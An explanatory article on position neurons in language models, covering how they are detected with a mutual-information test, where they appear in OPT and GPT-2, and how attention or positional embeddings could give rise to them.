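# Position neurons: units that track absolute token position in language models

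## What a position neuron is and how one is identified

Position neurons are units in the feed-forward layers of a language model whose firing depends mostly or entirely on a token's absolute position, which is its distance from the start of the input. One might fire at every position up to the 600th and at none after it, whether the text is an encyclopedia article or a Python file. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, described such neurons in OPT, a family of open models that Meta released in 2022, and called them "positional neurons". Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, then found similar neurons in GPT-2 models. Both model families are old, and newer models have largely dropped their way of supplying position information.

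### Tokens, positions and neurons

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Token positions are numbered from 1 up to a maximum, which is 1,024 in GPT-2 and 2,048 in OPT. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, both of which read from this vector and add to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

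Only attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vectors of the tokens it can attend to, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's residual stream. A causal mask limits the head to the current token and earlier ones. Apart from that mask, attention doesn't depend on token order, so a head on its own gives the same output if the earlier tokens are shuffled.

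GPT-2 and OPT make up for this with a learned positional embedding, a table that holds one trained vector per position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) writes the vector that enters the first layer at position $i$ as $x_i = e_i + p_i$, the token's embedding plus the position's. Rotary embedding (RoPE), the usual choice in newer models, rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. It adds nothing to the residual stream. Pythia-160M, which Gurnee's group studied alongside GPT-2, uses RoPE.

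The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately, through a wide layer of neurons (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small). Neuron $j$ has an input weight vector, a bias and an output vector. It computes

$$a_j = \sigma(w_{\text{in}}^j \cdot x + b^j)$$

and adds $a_j$ times its output vector to the residual stream. The input weights fix which vectors make the neuron fire, and the output vector fixes what firing does. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ is ReLU in OPT, which turns every negative number into exactly zero, and GELU in GPT-2, which is a smooth relative of ReLU. Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, single neurons are worth examining. Without it, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, one could rotate the whole hidden layer, undo the rotation afterwards and get the same output, so no single coordinate would have a special claim to mean anything.

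A feed-forward neuron receives only its own token's vector as input, so it can track position only if an earlier part of the model has added position information to that vector.

### The mutual information test

Voita's team found position neurons while counting dead neurons, which never fire on a large and varied body of text. Some neurons in OPT were almost dead, firing only at a few of the first positions across all kinds of data. This led the team to search systematically for neurons whose firing depends on position.

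The test treats each neuron as a yes/no variable. In a ReLU model this is simple, since a neuron either outputs zero or it doesn't. The team ran OPT on texts from Wikipedia, DM Mathematics (a set of mathematics problems) and Codeparrot (source code), and kept only texts that filled the whole window of $T = 2048$ tokens. Let $fr^{(pos)}$ be the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position $pos$, and $fr$ its firing rate over all positions together. The mutual information between firing and position is then

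$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{pos=1}^{T}\left[fr^{(pos)}\log\frac{fr^{(pos)}}{fr} + \left(1-fr^{(pos)}\right)\log\frac{1-fr^{(pos)}}{1-fr}\right]$$

Each bracket compares the firing rate at one position with the overall rate. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they diverge. The sum gives every position equal weight, so the texts must all be full-length. If some were shorter, late positions would occur less often than early ones, and the factor $1/T$ would be wrong. A neuron whose firing rate does not depend on position scores zero. Voita and colleagues count a neuron as positional if it scores above 0.05, but they do not give a derivation for this cut-off.

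The idealised cases below show what that number means. The paper gives no worked examples and does not state the base of its logarithm, so the values use made-up firing rates and natural logarithms. The last column gives the share of the variance in firing that position accounts for.

| Idealised neuron, T = 2048 | Mutual information | Above 0.05? | Variance explained by position |
|---|---|---|---|
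| Always on in half the positions, off in the rest | 0.693 | yes | 100% |
| Fires at a rate of 0.7 in one half, 0.3 in the other | 0.082 | yes | 16% |
| Firing rate climbs evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.062 | yes | 12% |
| Fires at a rate of 0.6 in one half, 0.4 in the other | 0.020 | no | 4% |
| Fires at exactly the first 10 positions | 0.031 | no | 100% |
| Fires at position 1 only | 0.004 | no | 100% |

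The highest possible score is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, because that is the most information a yes/no variable can hold. The cut-off is far lower, so it includes neurons whose firing depends only loosely on position. If a neuron fires at a rate of 0.7 over half the positions and 0.3 over the other half, something other than position accounts for 84% of the variance in its firing. Voita's team acknowledge this, writing that such a neuron is responsible for position "at least, to a certain extent".

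The neuron that fires at exactly the first ten positions fails the test, even though position completely determines its behaviour and it is just the kind of neuron that prompted the search. It fails because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the firing itself. A neuron that fires on fewer than about 0.9% of tokens has too little entropy to reach the 0.05 threshold, however strictly position controls it. A neuron that fires only at the start of the window would have to cover at least the first 18 positions to pass. With base-2 logarithms, the minimum would be 12 positions, and every verdict in the table would stay the same.

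The score also depends on window length, so a score from one length does not carry over to another. In windows of 512 tokens, which Gurnee's group used when correlating neurons across models, the same ten-position neuron would score 0.096 and pass easily.

Live neurons in the early layers fire more rarely in OPT's larger models than in its smaller ones, so a fixed cut-off may be harder to reach in the larger models for reasons unrelated to position. Dividing each score by the entropy of the neuron's firing would remove this effect. The ten-position neuron would then score 1, and the neuron with rates of 0.7 and 0.3 would score 0.12. The paper does not report this normalised score.

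The variance measure in the table's last column is older than the mutual information test. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) applied it to translation models. It measured how much knowing a word's position in the sentence reduces the variance in a neuron's activation, and separately how much knowing the token does. Many of the most important neurons in an English-Spanish model tracked position. The measure uses the actual activation values and does not require deciding what counts as firing. However, it also has a weakness, because it gives the maximum score to a neuron that fires at only one of the 2,048 positions.

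Both measures detect only an association between firing and position, which can also arise from the typical order of a text's content. Code files tend to open with import statements, for instance, so a neuron that responds to imports would fire more often near the start of any window that begins where a file begins. Mixing three different sources gives some protection, since encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code have few content patterns in common. The cut-off also helps. If code made up a third of the data, a neuron that fired on half of the first 100 tokens of code files and nowhere else would fire on about 0.8% of all tokens, too few to pass. A direct test would be to feed the model the same passage at different offsets and check whether the firing follows the passage or the position. Voita's team report no such experiment. For their cleanest neurons, they rely on the pattern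 staying the same across domains, which is good evidence, though weaker for the borderline cases.

Anyone repeating the test also has to allow for chance. With $n$ texts, a neuron that fires at a moderate rate regardless of position will still score about $1/(2n)$ because of random differences between positions. That is 0.01 with 50 texts and 0.001 with 500.

The method is appealing because it takes little compute. It needs only forward passes and a record of which neurons fired. By loading one layer at a time, the team ran its main experiments on a single GPU, for models of up to 66 billion parameters.

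### Four patterns

The score does not depend on the order of the positions, so it leaves out the shape of a neuron's response. A neuron that fires throughout the first half of the window and one that fires at every second token both score 0.693. Voita and colleagues therefore plot each selected neuron's activation frequency against position and sort the curves into four types.

- Oscillatory neurons switch on and off repeatedly along the window. In the clean version the neuron fires if and only if the position falls in a certain set of ranges.
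- Neurons that reach both extremes have some stretch where they always fire and another where they never do, without oscillating. Most of them are threshold neurons, which fire only before, or only after, some position.
- Neurons that reach one extreme have a stretch where they never fire, or a stretch where they always do, but not both. Elsewhere their firing also depends on other things.
- The rest vary strongly with position but have no stretch at 0 or 1. Their scores are usually lower.

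Each type has a strong and a weak version. Oscillatory neurons and those that reach one or both extremes are strong if their activation frequency in the relevant stretches is exactly 0 or 1, and weak if it only comes close. The remaining neurons have no such stretches, so they are classified by smoothness. They are strong if their frequency at one position is easy to predict from the frequencies at neighbouring positions. On a plot, a strong neuron of this kind appears as a thin line and a weak one as a thick, fuzzy line.

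These types differ in how much information they give about a token's position. A threshold neuron splits the window into two parts, so its output doesn't distinguish position 700 from position 1,900 if both lie on the same side. Several oscillatory neurons with shifted ranges can together narrow a position to a short interval. A neuron that reaches only one extreme gives less information than either, because in the rest of its range its firing depends partly on the text.

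### Units that resemble position neurons

Token detectors are the easiest neurons to distinguish from position neurons. In the OPT study, a neuron is a token detector if one to five tokens trigger it, it fires at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens is present, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its firing. A neuron that detects "school" fires wherever the word occurs, and since the word can occur anywhere, the neuron's mutual information with position is close to zero.

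Previous-token neurons fire according to the token just before the current one, wherever the pair appears in the window. They too should score near zero, because a position such as "one place after a comma" is relative rather than absolute. Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons in GPT-2 medium, mostly in layers 4 to 6, by rerunning their tests for token detectors with the labels shifted by one place.

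The definition is hard to apply to beginning-of-sequence neurons. Many models place a special marker token at the start of every input, and Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to it. Because the marker always coincides with position 1 in ordinary data, no statistic computed from that data can show whether such a neuron responds to the marker or to the position. Separating the two would require putting the marker in the middle of a text or beginning a text with something else. The mutual information test misses these neurons anyway, because they score only 0.004. The same ambiguity affects the search for token detectors, and Voita's team left the marker out of that search because it accounted for most of the firing of many neurons. In GPT-2, there is some reason to think that the position itself matters. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* reports that in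 layers 4 to 11, the key that an attention head computes from the first position's encoding points in much the same direction as the head's query bias, while keys from other positions tend to point away from it. However, this finding is about attention and does not settle what the neurons respond to.

Some units track distance from a boundary inside the text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined latents, the units of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to break a model's activations into interpretable parts. Working mainly on Gemma 2, the study found separate latents that track distance from the start of the context, of a paragraph and of a sentence. It compares only the first kind to position neurons. A unit that tracks distance from the last full stop would do badly on the mutual information test, because sentences begin at different places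 in different texts. In the first sentence of an input, distance from the start of the sentence equals distance from the start of the context, so a few short examples are not enough to tell such a unit from a position neuron.

The yes/no step, which records only whether a unit is active, can also hide a latent's response to position. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent, recurring across autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small, that is active on about 30% of tokens. Nearly all of these activations are weak and have no evident meaning, but at the first token the value is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. The yes/no step would show that the latent is active on almost a third of tokens, but would miss that its large value always occurs at the first.

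GELU neurons raise the same difficulty inside the model. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. The result is zero at an input of zero, dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs, and approaches zero again as they become more negative. A GELU neuron is therefore almost never exactly off, and when it looks off it may still be adding a small negative multiple of its output vector to the residual stream.

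Gurnee and colleagues write that they followed the OPT procedure and computed the mutual information "between activation and context position", while noting that OPT uses ReLU. They do not say how they decided whether a GELU neuron was firing, or whether they kept the cut-off of 0.05. The natural candidate for firing is an activation above zero, since they define activation frequency elsewhere in the paper as the share of values above zero. GELU's output is positive exactly when its input is, so a threshold of zero would separate inputs just as ReLU does. They may equally have divided the activations into more than two levels. Their plots show each neuron's mean activation and standard deviation at every position, so readers can judge how closely a neuron follows position without any cut-off. But without the missing details, a count of position neurons in GPT-2 is not strictly comparable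 with a count in OPT.

Many newer models use gated feed-forward layers such as SwiGLU, where a neuron's value is the product of two numbers that can each be positive or negative. A positive product can come from two positive or two negative factors, and a threshold at zero would not distinguish between these cases.

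## Which models have position neurons, and in which layers

Units that track position were found in recurrent networks before transformers existed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) found a cell in a character-level network whose value starts high and decays with each character until the next newline, so it tracks distance from a line break rather than absolute position. The recurrent translation models in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* have a unit that comes closer to tracking absolute position. Their encoder reads one sentence at a time, so a word's place in the sentence is its absolute position, which explains 92% of the variance of one top-ranked neuron.

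### OPT, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters

Voita and colleagues found position neurons in all eight sizes of OPT they tested, but the types differ with size. Oscillatory neurons are the most common type in models below 6.7 billion parameters. The larger models have no oscillatory neurons and instead have neurons that reach one or both extremes. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons that reach only one extreme replace those that reach both.

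The clearest oscillatory neurons are in the second layer of the 125M model. Ten of that layer's 3,072 neurons fire in sharply bounded ranges of positions. Each neuron has a similar set of ranges, shifted slightly further along the window from one neuron to the next. Together the ten cover every position, and none is redundant.

Neurons can cover every position without distinguishing each one from the rest. If their ranges repeated every 400 tokens, for example, positions 100 and 500 would activate exactly the same neurons. Other neurons would have to tell those positions apart, and threshold neurons could do that. Voita's team argue that repeating and threshold neurons together let small models work out absolute position "rather accurately". They infer this from plots of when the neurons fire and do not report trying to decode positions from the neurons.

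In OPT, the number of position neurons rises and falls over roughly the first third of the network, then rises and falls again over the rest. The first stage also contains the model's dead neurons and token detectors. The second stage has many position neurons too, but their patterns are weaker. In the 1.3B and 2.7B models, neurons that reach both extremes are the most common type in the first stage, and oscillatory neurons are the most common in the second. In the 13B and 30B models, neurons that reach both extremes are less prominent in the second stage than in the first.

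The 350M model applies LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream, after each attention and feed-forward block, while the other sizes apply it before. It also has no dead neurons, and its early layers lack the sparse, token-specific firing of the other sizes. It still has position neurons, so they do not depend on that sparsity.

### Do larger models rely less on absolute position?

Voita's team conclude from the comparison of model sizes that "stronger models tend to abstract away from absolute position". The disappearance of oscillatory neurons is a clear result, but it is evidence about single neurons, while the conclusion is about how much a whole model represents position.

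OPT is one model family with one training run per size, and its models differ in more than size. Meta trained the larger ones in bigger batches, so they received fewer weight updates for the same amount of text. Oscillatory neurons appear only after long training, at least in the 125M model that Voita's team checked, so the larger models may have had too few updates to develop any. But larger models also tend to learn more per update, so this explanation is possible but not established. Checkpoints from a large model trained for much longer would help to test it.

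The fixed cut-off of 0.05 makes it harder for neurons that fire rarely to qualify, but a clean oscillatory neuron passes if it fires at just 18 positions. The cut-off therefore can't have excluded any clean oscillatory neurons in the large models unless their ranges were tiny. It may have excluded weaker position neurons, which would distort any comparison of totals.

A more serious possibility is that a wide layer spreads position over many neurons that each fail the test. For example, 100 neurons might each fire at a rate of 0.6 in the first half of the window and 0.4 in the second. Each would score 0.020, well below the cut-off, but if they otherwise fired independently, counting how many were on would identify the correct half about 98% of the time. Real neurons respond to the same text and so are not independent, so more of them would be needed, but one feed-forward layer of the 66B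 model has 36,864 neurons, as many as all twelve layers of GPT-2 small combined. Training a simple classifier to predict position from a whole layer at once, and comparing its accuracy across model sizes, would test this possibility, but the OPT study does not do so.

Evidence from another family of models suggests that the position signal doesn't always shrink as models grow. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, studied RoPE models, whose attention scores should depend only on the distance between tokens. They predicted each attention head's scores using a separate free parameter for every distance, then added the two tokens' absolute positions as predictors and measured how much more of the variance this explained. Part of this extra variance comes from the causal mask, since a later token has more tokens to divide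 its attention among. They removed the mask and measured again to estimate the rest, which they attribute to position information in the residual stream.

| Llama model | Extra variance explained by absolute position | Part that remains without the causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.21% | 0.22% |
| 3B | 1.43% | 0.51% |
| 8B | 1.35% | 0.48% |

The total stays about the same, but the part in the residual stream, where a feed-forward neuron could read it, more than doubles from 1B to 3B and then levels off. No single direction carries much of the signal. In the 1B model, deleting the direction that best predicts position reduced the extra variance by only 3%, while switching off 52 randomly chosen heads reduced it by 17%.

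This experiment measures attention scores in inputs of 256 tokens, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't test the OPT claim directly. Removing the mask from a model trained with one also changes everything the model computes afterwards, so the split in the table is approximate. But the experiment does show a position signal that stays equally strong in larger models and isn't carried by any single component. A search for individual position neurons could easily miss it. The OPT results support the narrower claim that, in this family, neurons that respond to repeated ranges of positions are common in small models and absent from large ones.

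### GPT-2, across random seeds

Gurnee and colleagues asked whether the same neurons reappear when someone trains the same model again from a different random start. They used five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. For each neuron in one version, they searched each of the other four for the neuron with the most similar activations over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will match fairly well by chance. They therefore subtracted a baseline, the best match they could find after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. The result is the neuron's excess correlation:

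$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of version $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}$ is the same quantity after mixing.

Gurnee's group call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, and they acknowledge that they had no principled reason for choosing that threshold. In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons qualify, or roughly 1,530. For GPT-2 medium they report 1.23%, though their count of 1,253 out of 98,304 is 1.27%.

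Position neurons are one family of these universal neurons. They cluster in the first three layers (0 to 2) and show a variety of patterns. The paper plots 20 of them from GPT-2 small but does not give the total number.

This result has no counterpart to OPT's second stage, possibly because of the method. If position explains 40% of the variance in each of two neurons, and the rest of their activity is unrelated, their correlation cannot exceed 0.4. Neurons with weak position patterns, like those in OPT's second stage, would therefore rarely count as universal. The search for families started from universal neurons, so it could have missed a second stage in GPT-2.

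Position neurons recur across seeds even though each version learned its own positional embeddings. The vector for position 300 in one version has no built-in relation to the vector for position 300 in another, so the neurons can't result from the particular vectors that one training run produced. The neurons may recur because the embeddings settle into a similar overall arrangement every time, for example with neighbouring positions close together, which lets neurons divide them up in similar ways. They may also recur because certain position signals help the model predict text, whatever form the embeddings take.

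The older translation models give some support to the second explanation, because a recurrent network has no positional embeddings. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* compared 18 models, which differed in training data or target language. When neurons in an English-Spanish model were ranked by whether they had a good match in every other model, position explained between 63% and 92% of the variance of eight of the top ten. When a good match in only one other model was enough, the top ten included three such neurons. The parallel with transformers is loose, however, because a recurrent network can count words as it reads them and a transformer cannot.

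Neurons can also count as universal if their responses have the same general shape but switch at quite different positions. In a 512-token window, a neuron that fires up to position 200 has a correlation of 0.82 with one that fires up to position 250. Its correlation with one that fires up to position 368 is still 0.5, before subtracting the baseline.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five versions of GPT-2 small through training. Universal neurons made up 4.74% of all neurons after 100,000 steps and 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of those at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The study does not report position neurons separately, so it does not show whether they stabilize earlier or later than the rest.

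### Position latents in Gemma 2

Gemma 2 2B, an open model that Google released in 2024, uses RoPE. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examined sparse autoencoders for its residual stream, concentrating on latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Each latent corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. Using 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens, the study measured how far the residual stream pointed along that direction at each token. It then computed the rank correlation between this value and the token's distance from the start of the input, and classified latents with an absolute correlation above 0.4 as context-tracking. It identified sentence- and paragraph-tracking latents in the same way, using distance from the last full stop and the last newline respectively.

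Context-tracking latents occur at all depths. Sentence- and paragraph-tracking latents occur mainly before layer 10 of the model's 26. The newline is only a proxy for a paragraph break. When the researchers inserted extra newlines as formatting, a paragraph-tracking latent did not respond to them.

Rank correlation detects steady trends but misses repeating patterns. A signal that is on for the first half of the context and off for the second has an absolute rank correlation of 0.87 with position. A signal with three equal on-off cycles has only 0.29, which is below the threshold of 0.4, even though position determines it completely. The Gemma result is therefore little evidence about whether the model has neurons like OPT's oscillatory ones. The threshold is also lenient, since a correlation at that level accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks.

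A position latent is not conclusive evidence of a position neuron, because a residual stream direction that tracks position may come from attention alone or from many neurons that each contribute a little. The latents also may not match the model's own directions. Latents that are active this often overlap so much that an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations from mixtures of the true directions, a limitation noted in the study.

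Depth also means something different for latents than for neurons. A position neuron in layer 20 shows that layer 20 responds to position. A position direction in layer 20 could be left over from layer 2, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The context-tracking latents found throughout Gemma 2 are therefore compatible with position neurons throughout the model, only in its first layers, or nowhere.

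### The gap for RoPE models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published count of position neurons in any RoPE model. Gurnee's group included one such model, Pythia-160M, in their universality analysis and found that 1.26% of its neurons are universal, but they report neither position neurons in it nor an unsuccessful search for them. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) comes closest. It measures how much of the variance in feed-forward activations is explained by position, before and after the nonlinearity, in models with RoPE and in models without positional encoding. But it measures this for whole layers, so the same figure could come from a few neurons that follow position closely or from many that follow it slightly.

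The OPT and GPT-2 results may not carry over to other models. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) took a model with absolute positional embeddings and removed each position's vector from the activations, one layer at a time. This reduced accuracy more than removing a random vector of the same length. In a hybrid model with both absolute embeddings and RoPE, the difference vanished after layer 2, which suggests that later layers no longer relied on the vectors. If neurons in those layers still responded to position, they would have to get that information from another direction in the activations.

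Such directions seem to exist, since both Gemma 2 and the Llama models carry position information in the residual stream even though no position embedding is added to it. Ruscio and colleagues found that the residual stream's share of the position signal varies by model. In Mistral-7B, it grows from about half in the first layer to around 90% by layer 25 of 32. It stays near 60% throughout a 3B Llama model and near 20% throughout a 3B Qwen model. If these models have position neurons, they may be in different layers than in OPT or GPT-2.

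The signal is also strongest at the start of the input. In the 3B Llama model without its causal mask, absolute position explains an extra 11.4% of the variance in attention scores for the first five tokens, and about 0.1% for tokens beyond the 200th. Neurons that use this signal would probably separate the first few tokens from the rest. The mutual information test tends to miss such neurons in a long window, so counting them in a RoPE model would require the entropy-normalised score.

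## How position neurons arise, with and without positional embeddings

In GPT-2 and OPT, neurons can get position information directly from the learned positional embeddings. A model without positional embeddings must first compute this information through attention.

### The shape of GPT-2's position vectors

GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions, and nothing in its design makes the vectors for neighbouring positions similar. After training, however, the vectors form a smooth curve. In GPT-2 small, three directions out of 768 account for about 90% of the vectors' variance, and in those three directions the curve is a helix with roughly two turns. GPT-2 medium and large have similar helices, but the curve in GPT-2 XL is much less regular.

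Token vectors mostly point in different directions from position vectors. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports that the cosine similarity between a token vector and a position vector never exceeds 0.15. A neuron whose input weights point along the position directions therefore gets nearly the same input at a given position, whatever the token.

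The separation persists in later layers. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024) averaged the residual stream at each position over 6,400 texts and subtracted the overall mean, which leaves the average effect of position. In most layers of GPT-2, the resulting position vectors lie along a smooth, low-dimensional curve and are nearly orthogonal to the average effect of the text. The position vectors before and after the first layer are nearly orthogonal to each other, so the later ones aren't simply the input embedding carried forward.

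The smoothness seems to come from language data. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers, and its position curve was jagged. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for about 50% of the similarity pattern between positions in that model, compared with 99% in GPT-2.

### From a helix to an oscillatory neuron

A point moving along a helix has two coordinates that trace a circle and a third that advances steadily. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so at position $p$ it computes roughly

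$$w \cdot x_p + b \approx A\cos\left(\frac{2\pi p}{P} + \varphi\right) + kp + c$$

before the nonlinearity. Here $P$ is the number of positions per turn. The neuron's weights determine $A$, $\varphi$ and $k$, and its bias contributes to $c$.

Suppose that $P = 512$, $A = 2$, $k = 0$ and $c = -1$, values made up for illustration. The sum is positive when the cosine exceeds one half, which happens for a third of each 512-position cycle. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the neuron is oscillatory, repeatedly firing for about 171 positions and then staying off for about 341.

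Ten such neurons with evenly spaced phases divide each turn into 20 stretches, alternately 17 and 34 positions long. Three neurons fire in each long stretch and four in each short one. Each stretch has a different combination, so the ten neurons together identify which stretch of its turn a token is in. A neuron that reads only the steady advance ($A = 0$) crosses zero once, so it is a threshold neuron. Both types can therefore come from the same helix.

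LayerNorm complicates this slightly by rescaling each vector before it reaches the neuron. Gibson found that GPT-2's position vectors have fairly stable lengths after the first 100 positions, so the rescaling depends mostly on the token. It changes $A$ but not the neuron's bias. In the example, a token whose combined vector is 10% longer than usual would move each edge of the firing range inward by about five positions. The edges of each range would therefore vary slightly from token to token, but its centre would stay the same.

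A sparse autoencoder trained on the vectors that enter GPT-2 small's first layer gives some support to this account. About 50 of its 24,576 latents respond to position. Before the ReLU, their values are close to sine waves along the text, and the ReLU leaves only the peaks. Each latent peaks once within the 128 positions on which the autoencoder was trained, and together they cover that range. Beyond position 128, they fire in the wrong places and the reconstruction fails, as one would expect if each wave fits one stretch of the curve and then continues past it. Because latents are not neurons, this shows only that such readings are possible.

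Most neurons in GPT-2 small's first feed-forward layer probably don't respond to position. The layer's input weights, taken together, are largely insensitive to the strongest position directions. The layer could still contain position neurons, as long as they are a small minority of its 3,072 neurons.

GPT-2's early layers seem to do more than pass the helix along. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a 2025 post, plots the average activity of autoencoder latents at each position in GPT-2 small. In most layers, the average rises and falls twice over the window, matching the two turns of the helix. In layers 1 to 3, it rises and falls four times. Setting the position vectors to zero or shuffling them removed both patterns. Shuffling is a weak test, though, because it would scramble any plot against position even if every neuron still responded to the vectors in the same way.

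The post attributes the doubling to position neurons in early layers, but calls this explanation speculative. If one unit fires at the peaks of a wave and another at its troughs, their combined activity has two pulses per cycle, which could produce the doubling. The units' phases would have to cluster at opposite points, because with many evenly spaced phases the pulses would merge into a flat line. This does not explain why the activity returns to two cycles after layer 3, even though whatever the early layers added should still be in the residual stream.

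### OPT's embeddings are a harder case

In OPT, models with more periodic position embeddings don't have more oscillatory neurons, though we would expect them to if these neurons read a periodic embedding. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) measured the cosine similarity between position vectors in five sizes of OPT. In the 350M model, the similarity rises and falls with distance, as in GPT-2. The 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B models lack this periodic structure. Yet the 125M model has the ten clean oscillatory neurons described earlier, and oscillatory neurons are also common in the 1.3B and 2.7B models.

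The two findings can both be true because cosine similarity compares whole vectors. If a circular component made up 5% of each vector's squared length, it would move the similarity by at most 0.05 in either direction, which is easy to miss beside a larger overall decline. A neuron could still pick out that component with its input weights and amplify it.

Alternatively, OPT-125M may build its oscillatory neurons without a periodic embedding. The ten neurons are in the second layer, so they can receive input from neurons in the first. If one first-layer neuron fires after position 200 and another after position 300, a second-layer neuron can add the first neuron's output and subtract a large multiple of the second's, so that it responds only in a range that starts at 200. Several such pairs would give several ranges. One could distinguish the two explanations by splitting each oscillatory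 neuron's input into the part that comes directly from the position table and the part that the first layer added.

Position embeddings also vary too much between models for the helix, a simple low-dimensional curve, to be a general explanation. Luo and Love found that CodeParrot, a GPT-2-style model trained on Python, has a different periodic pattern from GPT-2 of about the same size. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained a six-layer encoder with learned position vectors. The two strongest directions held only 23.4% of the variance in those vectors, compared with 94.1% in a variant that kept position and meaning in separate parts of the vector.

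### Two training experiments

Voita and colleagues trained their own 125M-parameter models to see when position neurons appear and whether the neurons need positional embeddings. They used OPT's standard setup, but with a dataset of about 3 billion tokens instead of 180 billion.

The first experiment compared a model with positional embeddings after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 training batches. The model had strong position neurons at all three points, but oscillatory ones only at 300,000. The researchers conclude that learning absolute position takes longer training. Under the helix account, the delay may occur because the position vectors need time to settle into a regular curve before a neuron can respond to repeated ranges of positions. This explanation is a guess, since the researchers do not report how the vectors changed during training.

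The second experiment used a NoPos model, which has no positional encoding of any kind, trained for 300,000 batches. This model also developed many strong position neurons, including threshold neurons, but no oscillatory ones. Position neurons can therefore form without positional embeddings.

The first result makes the second harder to interpret. If oscillatory neurons do not appear until somewhere between 150,000 and 300,000 batches in a model that receives position at its input, a NoPos model may need more training to develop them. The experiments also used only one small model size, and the team do not report repeating them with other random seeds.

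### How attention can count tokens

Before Voita's experiments, Haviv, Ram and colleagues showed in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) that NoPos models represent absolute position. They trained small separate networks to predict a token's position from the residual stream of a 1.3B NoPos model. The predictions were no better than chance at the start of the model but became informative within four layers. By the middle layer, they were about as accurate as those for a model with learned positional embeddings. The NoPos model also predicted text almost as well as that model, with a perplexity of 13.10 against 13.05 (lower is better).

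Haviv's team conjectured that the causal mask lets the model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. As evidence, they trained a model without the mask to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Its perplexity was 147 without positional information and about 4 with it.

A simple calculation shows how such counting could work. Suppose an attention head at position $t$ spreads its attention evenly over all $t$ tokens it can see. Suppose also that the first token has a component of 1 along some direction, and every other token has 0. The head's output along that direction is then

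$$\frac{1}{t}(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{t}$$

A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(1/t - 0.01)$ fires only before position 100. With the signs reversed, it fires only after position 100.

This would explain why the NoPos model has threshold neurons but no oscillatory ones. The signal $1/t$ only decreases, so a single neuron that receives it can cross zero only once. To switch on and off repeatedly, a neuron would have to combine the outputs of several threshold neurons from earlier layers.

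The signal also becomes less precise later in the text. In practice, the other tokens' components would not be exactly zero. If they vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, averaging leaves noise of about $0.01/\sqrt{t}$. The table shows how far this noise would typically shift a neuron's switching point.

| Position | Signal $1/t$ | Drop to the next position | Typical error in position |
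|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.3 tokens |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10 tokens |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | about 300 tokens |

Haviv and colleagues saw the same tendency in their probe, which was more accurate early in the text than later. A model could make late positions easier to tell apart by giving the first token extra attention. If the first token had 100 times the weight of any other, its share of the attention at position $t$ would be $100/(99 + t)$, and the drop from position 1,000 to 1,001 would be about 80 times larger than with equal weights.

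*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that if every input begins with a start token, the first layer of a NoPos model can compute absolute position and write it to the residual stream. The proof shows only that training could find weights that do this. Among the trained models the paper compared, the NoPos model's attention patterns were most similar to those of a model with a relative position scheme and least similar to those of models with absolute or rotary embeddings. This doesn't contradict Haviv's result, since a model can hold absolute position in the residual stream while its attention heads mostly use distance.

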